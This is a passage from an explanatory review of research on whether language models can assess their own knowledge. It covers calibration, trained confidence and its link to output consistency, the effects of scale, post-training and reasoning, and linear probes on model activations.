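The smallest Qwen model gives the cleanest comparison, because its accuracy hardly changed. Park and colleagues' figures imply that before training it said yes to about 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, it still said yes to about 58% of the questions it got right, but to only 23% of those it got wrong. In the other models, training also changed the answers to the questions, so part of the gain could come from the models becoming easier to predict. Unlike meta-d′, this d′ does not correct for how well the model does on the questions.

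Park and colleagues also trained the same models with Kapoor and colleagues' method. On the smallest Qwen model, that method cut the calibration error from 80.4% to 7.8% but raised the AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.70. The evolution strategy raised the AUROC to 0.75.

The gains carried over to three other sets of factual questions without more training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's d′ rose from 0.34 to 0.84, but the share of its self-reports that matched its actual performance fell from 82.8% to 62.4%. These questions were harder than trivia, and the trained model answered only 22.6% of them correctly, so saying no every time would have matched 77.4%. Its d′ and match rate together imply that it said yes to about 40% of the questions it got wrong. As with Kadavath and colleagues' arithmetic questions, the model's ability to separate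 questions it could answer from those it couldn't carried over better than its overall level of confidence did.

In their last test, Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation. They taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia only. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Accuracy after the lessons was about 50%, which suggests that the model could answer the half it had studied and failed the rest. Park and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't need familiar wording to judge what it knows. The test doesn't quite establish this, because the model had seen the studied questions word for word and could have told the two halves apart just by recognising their wording.

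### Two signals behind one number

Each of these studies leaves open what the trained confidence depends on. Yax and colleagues built their experiments around that question. They trained ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy before answering. To keep reasoning out of it, they had the models answer multiple-choice questions at once, and accuracy here means the probability of the correct option. They used five sets of questions:

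- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with 4 options and with 10.
- MedMCQA, medical exam questions with 4 options.
- Computer-generated arithmetic questions, with 4 options and with 10.

The researchers held back whole topics for testing, instead of individual questions. Models trained on MedMCQA, for example, saw no questions on ophthalmology, physiology or skin during training. They searched 10,000 random splits for one with similar accuracy on the training and test topics, so that the test topics would not simply be harder.

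Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, which is close to useless. They then added LoRA matrices and a linear probe on the last layer, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. On topics held back from training, the correlation rose to 0.73.

Training probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the first figure comes from a number the model wrote and the second from a probe on its internal activity. An untrained model may hold much more information than 0.04 suggests. Yax and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but note that an untrained probe would be no better as a baseline, because its output is arbitrary, and their main findings concern the trained models anyway.

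#### The U-shaped plot

Yax and colleagues plotted the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B against its accuracy on each of the held-back medical questions, and the points unexpectedly formed a U. Confidence was high where accuracy was high, lower where accuracy was intermediate, and high again on many questions where accuracy was close to zero. On those questions, the model put nearly all its probability on one wrong option.

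Output consistency has exactly this shape. For a question with four options:

| Probabilities, right option first | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10%, 70%, 10%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The trained confidence rose almost linearly with output consistency. It correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), even though Yax and colleagues had trained it to predict accuracy.

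Training can produce this without any fault in the method. The loss punishes squared errors, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome given whatever information the predictor has:

$$\hat c(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid x]$$

Suppose the only useful information $x$ is how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Take 100 questions on which the model puts 97% on one option, and suppose that option is right on 90 of them. On the other ten, it puts about 1% on the correct option. Its average accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.87$, so the best prediction is 87% on all 100 questions, including the ten it gets wrong. This reasoning also fits the finding by Yax and colleagues that the model never predicted less than 25%, the score for guessing among four options, though its real accuracy was often lower. A model that splits its probability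 evenly scores 25%, and a model that does better than chance averages more than 25% when it favours one option.

#### Near and far from the training questions

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. After training on arithmetic, the same model's confidence on held-back arithmetic questions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. Across all ten models, confidence had a higher correlation with accuracy than with consistency on the two arithmetic sets, by 0.27, and a lower one on the other three, by 0.12.

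The arithmetic test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number. The training questions included one-digit addition and subtraction and multiplication by larger numbers, so the test questions were always similar to some on which the model had practised predicting its success. But philosophy is much less similar to the law and chemistry questions in MMLU-Pro. Yax and colleagues suspected that this similarity determines which signal the trained confidence follows, and tested this by running every trained model on the test topics of all five sets.

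| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

The first two rows come from the same trained models, whose confidence switched from following accuracy to following consistency when the subject changed. The third row shows that arithmetic questions alone don't make confidence follow accuracy, because the confidence of models trained on exam questions also followed consistency on arithmetic.

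For a finer measure, they used a separate model to place every question as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. They measured each test question's distance from the 100 nearest training questions, and compared it with whether the confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency. Confidence moved from accuracy towards consistency as the distance grew, with a correlation of 0.49. Some of that may reflect differences between the sets instead of distance. Unusually, the difficulty of an arithmetic question can be judged from the operation and the number of digits, and a model could learn that pattern from examples and apply it to a new kind of sum, whereas no such pattern links the difficulty of a law question to that of a philosophy question.

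The correlation with output consistency peaked early in training and stayed at that level. On exam questions, the models learned later to predict almost perfectly their accuracy on the training questions, but that skill did not extend to the test topics. They seem to have memorised their successes and failures.

#### A shortcut through the output?

A probe on the last layer is next to the calculation of the option probabilities, so it might only be measuring how concentrated they are. To check, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the confidence almost stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic, but it still followed consistency on exam questions as closely as before. If the original probe had only been measuring concentration, its tracking of consistency should have weakened instead.

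Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking first-person metacognition, because the model reads something about its own state. They call accuracy tracking third-person, because an outsider could learn the same thing by watching the model answer enough questions. Nelson and colleagues' table of question difficulty was third-person in this sense, and it predicted students' memory test results better than the students themselves did. In language models, the third-person signal is the more accurate of the two but only works on questions like those the model has practised on, whereas the first-person signal is available on any subject.

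#### Why a confident mistake may look like knowledge

Language models learn from text that contains errors. If a model has learned a misconception thoroughly, its confidence and internal activity may be the same for the false statement as for a true one. Yax and colleagues argue that such mistakes may be undetectable from the model's internal activity. Similarly, someone who was taught as a child that the eye is full of aqueous humour cannot find the error by examining their own certainty.

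They add an informal argument that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible for any finite system. If a system uses most of its fixed capacity to store knowledge, a complete account of what it does and doesn't know has to fit in the remainder, and must also describe that remainder. At most, this argument rules out a complete account, and a partial one could still be useful. A short description such as "good on capital cities, poor on rivers" covers many facts, and a model could use it to decline questions about rivers.

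Gekhman and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues trained probes that picked up signs of some confident mistakes that the models' answer probabilities missed. Both groups looked at the models' activity when an answer was already in the prompt, while Yax and colleagues' models were given only the question and its options. An estimate made before the model answers may miss errors that an estimate made afterward can sometimes catch.

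Yax and colleagues' models were small, and they ran them at reduced numerical precision to fit on one graphics processor. A larger model might have a general signal of accuracy that these lack. Output consistency is also easy to define for multiple-choice questions, because the options are listed, but harder to measure for written answers, because one answer can be worded in many ways. It is therefore unclear whether confidence trained on written answers follows consistency in the same way, and Kadavath and colleagues' transfer results, though they come from written answers, aren't enough to tell.

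If the finding holds more widely, it matters most for systems that use trained confidence to decide whether to answer questions on subjects missing from the training data. Such a system would refuse when the model's answers vary and answer when they are settled. In the example of 100 settled answers, all with 87% confidence, no cutoff separates the ten mistakes from the 90 correct answers.

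## Comparisons across model sizes and stages of training

Training a model on its own record of successes can improve its self-assessment, but developers more often build larger models, turn base models into assistants, train models to reason at length or teach them new facts. Nearly all of these changes also affect how many questions a model gets right, and that alone can change its self-assessment score.

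### Four sizes of one model

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same architecture and the same training on 850 billion tokens of text, so size was the only planned difference, and few later comparisons isolate the effect of size as well.

On lettered multiple-choice and true/false questions from BIG Bench, larger models had lower calibration error in almost all cases. They were also more accurate, but that probably doesn't explain the trend, since the researchers found no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration across BIG Bench's tasks.

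Larger models also gave better P(True) estimates on most measures, and filtering answers by P(True) raised their accuracy more. The Brier score was an exception on arithmetic, school mathematics and programming, because the smallest models got almost everything wrong on these tasks and could score well by rating every answer near 0%.

A larger model may also judge answers better simply because it can answer more of the questions correctly. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which of Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU questions were right when both models could see the answers. When the answers were hidden, the two did about equally well.

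Models estimate P(IK) without seeing a proposed answer, so its trend with size is more informative. After being trained to predict P(IK) on trivia alone, larger models generally had a higher AUROC on arithmetic, filling in missing words and writing Python functions. This is the best evidence from 2022 that self-assessment improves with size, but larger models might only be better at recognising which questions are hard for any model.

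### Newer and larger models

Fu and colleagues asked seven post-trained models whether they could answer trivia questions, and computed the score $J$ from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then trained each model's yes/no judgment on its own results and measured $J$ again.

| Model | Accuracy before training | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | 0.519 | 0.732 |
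| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 0.529 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 0.739 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 0.724 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | 0.762 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 0.672 | 0.717 |

Before training, the AUROC rose by 0.30 from the smallest Qwen model to the largest. Most of the increase came between the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy was nearly the same. Llama answered the most questions correctly but had a lower AUROC than a Qwen model that answered about half as many correctly, so a model that knows more answers isn't necessarily better at judging which ones it knows.

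Training narrows the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models from 0.30 to about 0.10. Much of the size trend therefore seems to reflect how well untrained models can report on themselves, more than what information they have. The result for the smallest model is doubtful, because training its judgment also cut its accuracy to about 6%.

The larger models ranked questions better, but they were not more likely to decline. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model leaned towards "yes" on 62% of the questions it got wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model did so on only 8%, but it also leaned towards "no" on 68% of the questions it got right.

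In a separate experiment, two Llama 2 models had AUROCs near 0.52 before training and exactly 0.500 afterwards. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on correctness isn't always enough to produce a useful judgment. But the training may have failed, since a model that gives every question the same score also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and Kapoor and colleagues did train Llama 2 to judge answers it had already given.

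*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at nearly every size, even below 1 billion parameters, and their calibration error was not correlated with accuracy.

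This seems to conflict with the 2022 trend, but the two studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities the models gave to answer letters, and a small model may have trouble with the lettered format. The other study sampled written answers, which avoids that format.

Among the overconfident models, most of them post-trained, calibration error tended to fall as accuracy rose, because a model that gets 90% of answers right can't overstate its accuracy by more than 10 points. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration beyond the effect of this limit.

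#### Frontier models

The evidence of improvement is mixed for the strongest commercial models. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them try the tasks in a separate conversation. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less accurately, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models.

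A second experiment removed the advantage of being more accurate. Barkan and colleagues offered the models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything earns nothing on average. If a model accepts a share $a_s$ of the tasks it can solve and $a_u$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

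$$\tfrac12(a_s - a_u)$$

A model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 83% of the others earns 6 cents a contract. If it accepts fewer tasks without getting better at ranking them, taking 64% of the solvable ones and 36% of the others, it earns 14 cents.

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more after seeing their earlier failures, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly. All the models still predicted success more than half the time. Their decisions were close to rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so their losses came from errors in those estimates.

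The newest models in that study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. In a later test by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best calibration of nine models. This fits the Claude trend, but Sonnet 4.6 also solved the most problems.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tries to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about AI systems. It compares how well six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models predict their own behaviour in four tests, including one of capability. When the models saw the test item, the frontier models scored 0.36 on self-prediction and the smaller models scored 0.32. The frontier models' scores did not drop when the researchers removed the reference to the model itself from the question, and their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. So far, scale seems to have improved models' ability to predict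 what AI assistants do in general. But most of these tests concern behaviour such as flattery, so the result may not hold for factual questions.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) corrects for accuracy mathematically. It measures how much a model's confidence reveals about whether its answer is right, as a share of the total uncertainty about that:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

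Here $H$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, and $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. The least accurate model in the study had the highest metacognitive information.

These comparisons don't identify what causes a trend in a commercial model family. The size, training text and post-training can all change from one Claude or GPT model to the next, and companies publish little about any of them. This is why Nakkiran and colleagues had to use accuracy as a stand-in for scale. The Claude trend could come from size, or from something in Anthropic's post-training that other companies don't do.

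### What post-training does to the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also tested assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce the outputs that people prefer. The assistants looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. That temperature lowers a 99% probability on one of two options to about 86%. Since the same adjustment worked on all three sets, RLHF had apparently exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

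OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the other early case. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why this might happen. Pretraining penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. As in P(IK) training, the average penalty is lowest when the probability matches the real frequency. A model that puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time could therefore reduce its penalty by lowering the 70% to 60%. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume that pretraining makes the adjustments that are easy for the model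 to learn. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and has no equivalent penalty, so it does not inherently preserve calibration.

The theory requires the model to be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed, but not to know which answer is right. This kind of calibration is therefore compatible with Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence often follows output consistency, even when the consistent answer is wrong.

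Comparing stages of a single model isolates the effect of post-training better than comparing different models. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one further trained on example answers, and one that then also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two much less so. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B with identical training data. Training on example answers gave good calibration, and reinforcement learning and DPO made it worse. In the paper's DPO training on trivia and mathematics, however, the rejected answer was always blank, so the model learned to prefer a right answer to a blank one but never to a wrong one. DPO with other pairs might do less harm.

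Adjusting the temperature may not fix every problem with a chat model's confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and finds that wording consistently accounts for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers. If a chat model always says "vitreous" to one wording and "aqueous" to another, samples from either wording alone will make it look certain, and no fixed temperature would reveal the disagreement.

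The chat format also distorts a model's confidence, because it marks which turns are its own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites 2026 work in which post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it.

These results don't mean that every assistant is badly calibrated. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, tests ways of restoring calibration on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen partly for their notably poor calibration.

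### Reasoning models

Long reasoning violates the condition in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, because a model usually can't tell what its answer will be until it has worked through the problem. Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but miscalibrated when they reasoned first. When they reasoned on GSM8K, they were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the correct total and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the most common answer is right but the confidence is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder competition-style problems.

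Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. The four models with reasoning switched on judged themselves no better than the others did, and sometimes worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The final estimates ranked the tasks significantly better than the first ones in only four of the ten models.

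Reasoning also changes how well a model can answer, so an accurate self-assessment has to change with it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models on questions that compare two scientists, and checks separately whether the model knows the fact about each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew both facts, it still got 19.0% of the comparisons wrong at low reasoning effort and 2.6% wrong at high effort. An estimate of its accuracy that was right at low effort would therefore be too low at high effort. Across model families, models usually stated lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but their confidence in wrong answers was often still high.

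In tests on videos, *TRAPSBench* (2026) finds that reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline unanswerable questions 4 to 13 percentage points more often. Cutting the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed its calibration. The effect of reasoning may depend on how developers train a model to reason. *CALIBER* trains the confidence estimates a model gives before and after reasoning, each against its own target, and reports better calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy.

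### Teaching a model new facts

A model may also learn new facts after its main training. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary training on questions and answers raised accuracy in all seven of their models but lowered the AUROC of the yes/no judgment in six. The largest drop was 0.220, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some models became underconfident, and the larger Qwen models became overconfident.

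In their main experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and held back 1,000 others.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training questions | 0.680 | 0.874 |
| Accuracy, held-back questions | 0.672 | 0.546 |
| AUROC, training questions | 0.702 | 0.458 |
| AUROC, held-back questions | 0.688 | 0.519 |

After the update, the model judged that it could answer almost every question. But its accuracy on the held-back questions fell by 13 points, so the training damaged its ability to answer as well as its judgment of whether it could. When Fu and colleagues repeated the update three times with different random seeds and slightly different settings, the held-back AUROC averaged 0.627, so the typical loss is probably smaller than the one in the table.

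They also used MEMIT, a method that writes facts directly into a model's weights, to add 200 facts. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, and accuracy on ordinary trivia barely changed. The AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553 on the new facts and from 0.726 to 0.709 on trivia. These drops are small, but general damage to the model is a less likely explanation here.

When a method improves a model's judgment of whether it knows an answer, the model's accuracy has to be checked too. In one run, training Llama 3.1 8B on facts and then on judgment gave an AUROC of 0.836, the highest for that model, but its accuracy fell to 8.6%. With a lower learning rate, accuracy was 73.5% and the AUROC was 0.749.

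#### Where the judgment forms

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. To find which layers matter for the yes/no judgment, Fu and colleagues scrambled the model's internal activity at the subject of a question, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and checked whether the original judgment returned. In the Qwen2.5 models, restoring the activity had the strongest effect about two-thirds of the way up the stack. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for each of the six wordings they tried.

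Earlier work with the same technique located factual recall in middle layers, about a third of the way up. Training on facts also changed mostly the weights in the early and middle layers, while training on judgments changed those in the late layers. This would explain how an update can change a model's facts without adjusting its judgments.

However, the late signal appeared whether the model was right or wrong, so it follows the model's verdict and not necessarily whether that verdict is correct. Any yes/no answer might produce such late activity as the model prepares to write the word. Fu and colleagues say that their result doesn't prove a separate mechanism for self-judgment.

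#### Retraining the judgment with the knowledge

Their remedy keeps two sets of small added weights, one for facts and one for judgment, and trains them in three stages.

1. The model answers each question 32 times. Where an answer is wrong, the researchers replace only the wrong words with the right ones, and train only on the answer words. They save copies of the model along the way.
2. They freeze those copies and train the judgment weights to predict, for each copy, whether it answers each question correctly.
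3. Reinforcement learning trains the model to reason briefly, say whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't.

The second stage does most of the work. If $\varphi$ stands for the judgment weights, $\kappa_t$ for the fact weights in copy $t$ (numbered from 0 to $T$), and $y_t(q)$ for whether that copy answers question $q$ correctly, the loss over a set $Q$ of questions is

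$$L(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{|Q|(T+1)}\sum_{q}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log P_{\kappa_t,\varphi}\bigl(y_t(q)\mid q\bigr)$$

If a model learns the answer to a question halfway through training, the label for whether it knows the answer is "no" for early copies and "yes" for later ones. The question's text and general difficulty are the same each time, so a judgment that matches both labels must respond to something that changed in the model. That could be knowledge of the particular fact, although a cruder sign that the model has had more training would also help.

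In the third stage, the model gets 2 points for a correct answer after "yes" and −2 for a wrong answer when it can't answer the question. For saying "no", it gets 0.5 if it can't answer and gives a valid explanation, and −1 if it can answer. If $p$ is the chance that the model can answer the question, the average score is $4p - 2$ for "yes" and $0.5 - 1.5p$ for "no", so "yes" scores higher when $p$ is above about 45%.

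| Stage, held-back questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Said yes, got it wrong | Said no, would have got it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.672 | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| After corrected answers | 0.679 | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| After judgment training | 0.699 | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.692 | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

The last two columns are shares of the questions the model got wrong and of those it got right. Even the final model reports that it can answer 43% of the questions it gets wrong. EliCal, an existing method that trains a model to report its confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the model before any update, though it lowered accuracy to 0.622. The new method therefore has an advantage only on models whose knowledge has changed.

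The judgment also needs retraining after each update to the model. Over three successive updates, the AUROC of a judgment trained only after the first fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while that of a judgment retrained each time stayed near 0.80. After the third update, the outdated judgment was wrongly "yes" for 75% of the questions the model failed, compared with 20% for the retrained one.

Fu and colleagues then tested what influences the retrained judgment. Among 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, the average $J$ was 0.41 where the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 where the model nearly always repeated the same one. They also put a few words in front of each question. Unrelated words lowered the average $J$ from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. False sentences on the same topic raised the average $J$ to 0.77, although accuracy fell slightly.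 They did not run these tests on the model before retraining, so it may already have been sensitive to such clues.

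## Reading a model's internal activity before it answers

Training a model to judge itself also changes the model, and in some of Fu and colleagues' runs this badly damaged its answers. A probe leaves the model unchanged. If a probe trained on a model's activity while the model reads a question can predict whether the model will answer correctly, that activity already contains information correlated with success.

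### How a linear probe works

At each layer and each token, a model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation vector. The vector at the last token of a question can reflect the whole question but none of the answer. To train a probe, a researcher collects this vector, $h$, for many questions, lets the model answer them, and marks the answers. A linear probe then multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

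$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, the same penalty as in P(IK) training. The weights define one direction in activation space, and a question's score depends on how far along that direction its vector lies. Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier could do much of its own computation on the vector, while a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of values the model has already computed.

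A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To answer a question about opera, a model has to represent that the question is about opera. If the model is weak on opera, a probe can learn to give opera questions low scores, even if nothing in the model tracks that weakness. A model could also contain a real estimate of its chances of being right that has no effect on what it writes. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did at the line break after an answer.

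### From a name to a single fact

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how much a model knows about someone or something from the name alone. They gave models a text such as "This document describes Napoleon" and recorded the activity at the end of the name, about three-quarters of the way through the model's layers. A linear probe then predicted what share of questions about Napoleon the model would answer correctly.

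Gottesman and Geva tested open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 3,472 names, with about five questions for each. The correlation between the accuracy a probe predicted and the model's actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68, depending on the model. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.25 to 0.32. Raw page views may be a poor baseline, though, because rescaled page views predicted the accuracy of one model's biographies almost as well as a probe did (0.65 against 0.66).

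The probe also detected knowledge that a model had stopped expressing. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia passages about one subject at a time. On average, its accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score by 0.18, but its accuracy on other subjects fell while their probe scores hardly changed. For 85 of these other subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24. The researchers recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by copying the activity at the subject's name from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between. The model still had the knowledge, but its later layers kept it out of the answers. A probe score can therefore accurately reflect what a model has stored but overestimate how often it will answer correctly.

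A score for a whole subject, such as 55% for Napoleon, doesn't show whether the model knows a particular fact, such as which military academy he attended. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) therefore looked for a signal about individual facts. Their data covered 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of these, Gemma 2 2B knew some of the facts but not others, so recognising the name would not be enough to tell which facts it knew.

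Researchers gave the model unfinished statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and trained probes on the activity at the last token. They counted a fact as known if more of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable tokens than among the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. This definition is loose, because an answer whose tokens rank 400th counts as known even though the model would almost never write it. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.896, but they were separating facts the model had some trace of from facts it had almost none of, which is easier than separating right answers from wrong ones.

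The signal was fairly robust to changes in the prompt. Quotation marks around the name lowered the AUROC to about 0.88, and an unrelated sentence about a cat lowered it to 0.871. Putting other facts about the same subject first lowered it to 0.771.

Tamoyan and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, a family of different sizes trained on the same text. At 70 million parameters, the AUROC was 0.551, close to guessing. It was 0.842 at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.846 at 12 billion, so the signal stopped getting noticeably clearer beyond a certain size. They report that the probe's accuracy gain over a simple baseline grows with model size, but the baseline's accuracy fell from 82% to 67%, which left more room for a gain. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the signal appeared early in training. Tamoyan and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the model produce or use the signal.

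### A direction learned from trivia

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe trained on trivia also works on other subjects. The study used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and one greedy answer per question.

To choose a layer, they set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a probe at every second layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the large ones. For each model they kept the layer with the best AUROC on questions left out of training. Probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

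At the chosen layer, they used a simpler probe than the one described above. They averaged the activation vectors of the questions the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and of those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and took the difference as the direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. The direction is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with activation (4, 1) scores $(1.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/5 = 1.7$. The score is positive, so the question falls on the side of the right answers.

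They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was to ask each model, before it answered, how confident it was that it could answer correctly. The other was to predict the model's success from a text embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's wording. Like the probe, this predictor learned from the model's results on trivia. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

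| Questions | Probe | Text predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in nearly every case. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the probe 0.835. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 on cities and medals, so the model probably gave nearly every question the same number.

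On trivia, the text predictor did better than the probe, even though it used only the wording of the questions and a record of the model's past results. A version that used decision trees averaged 0.86. The probe did better on the other subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the model's activity contains information about its own competence that the question's text lacks. But the text predictor may have learned patterns specific to trivia, and a language model's activity may be a better guide than the text predictor to how hard a question is for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also training probes on other models' activity.

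The probe transferred well to birth years, cities and simple arithmetic, but weakly to medals. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it performed close to chance for all six models. Training it on more trivia questions didn't help.

The activity does contain some information about whether the model will solve a math problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained the probe on GSM8K to predict which problems the model would get right. Its predictions were correct 65 to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for the probe trained on trivia. Success on trivia and success on math seem to lie along different directions in the activity. The example answers in the prompt contained only a final number, so the models probably answered without working, and they solved only 11 to 44% of the problems. A model that reasons first would succeed on different problems, and the experiment doesn't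 show whether a probe could predict which.

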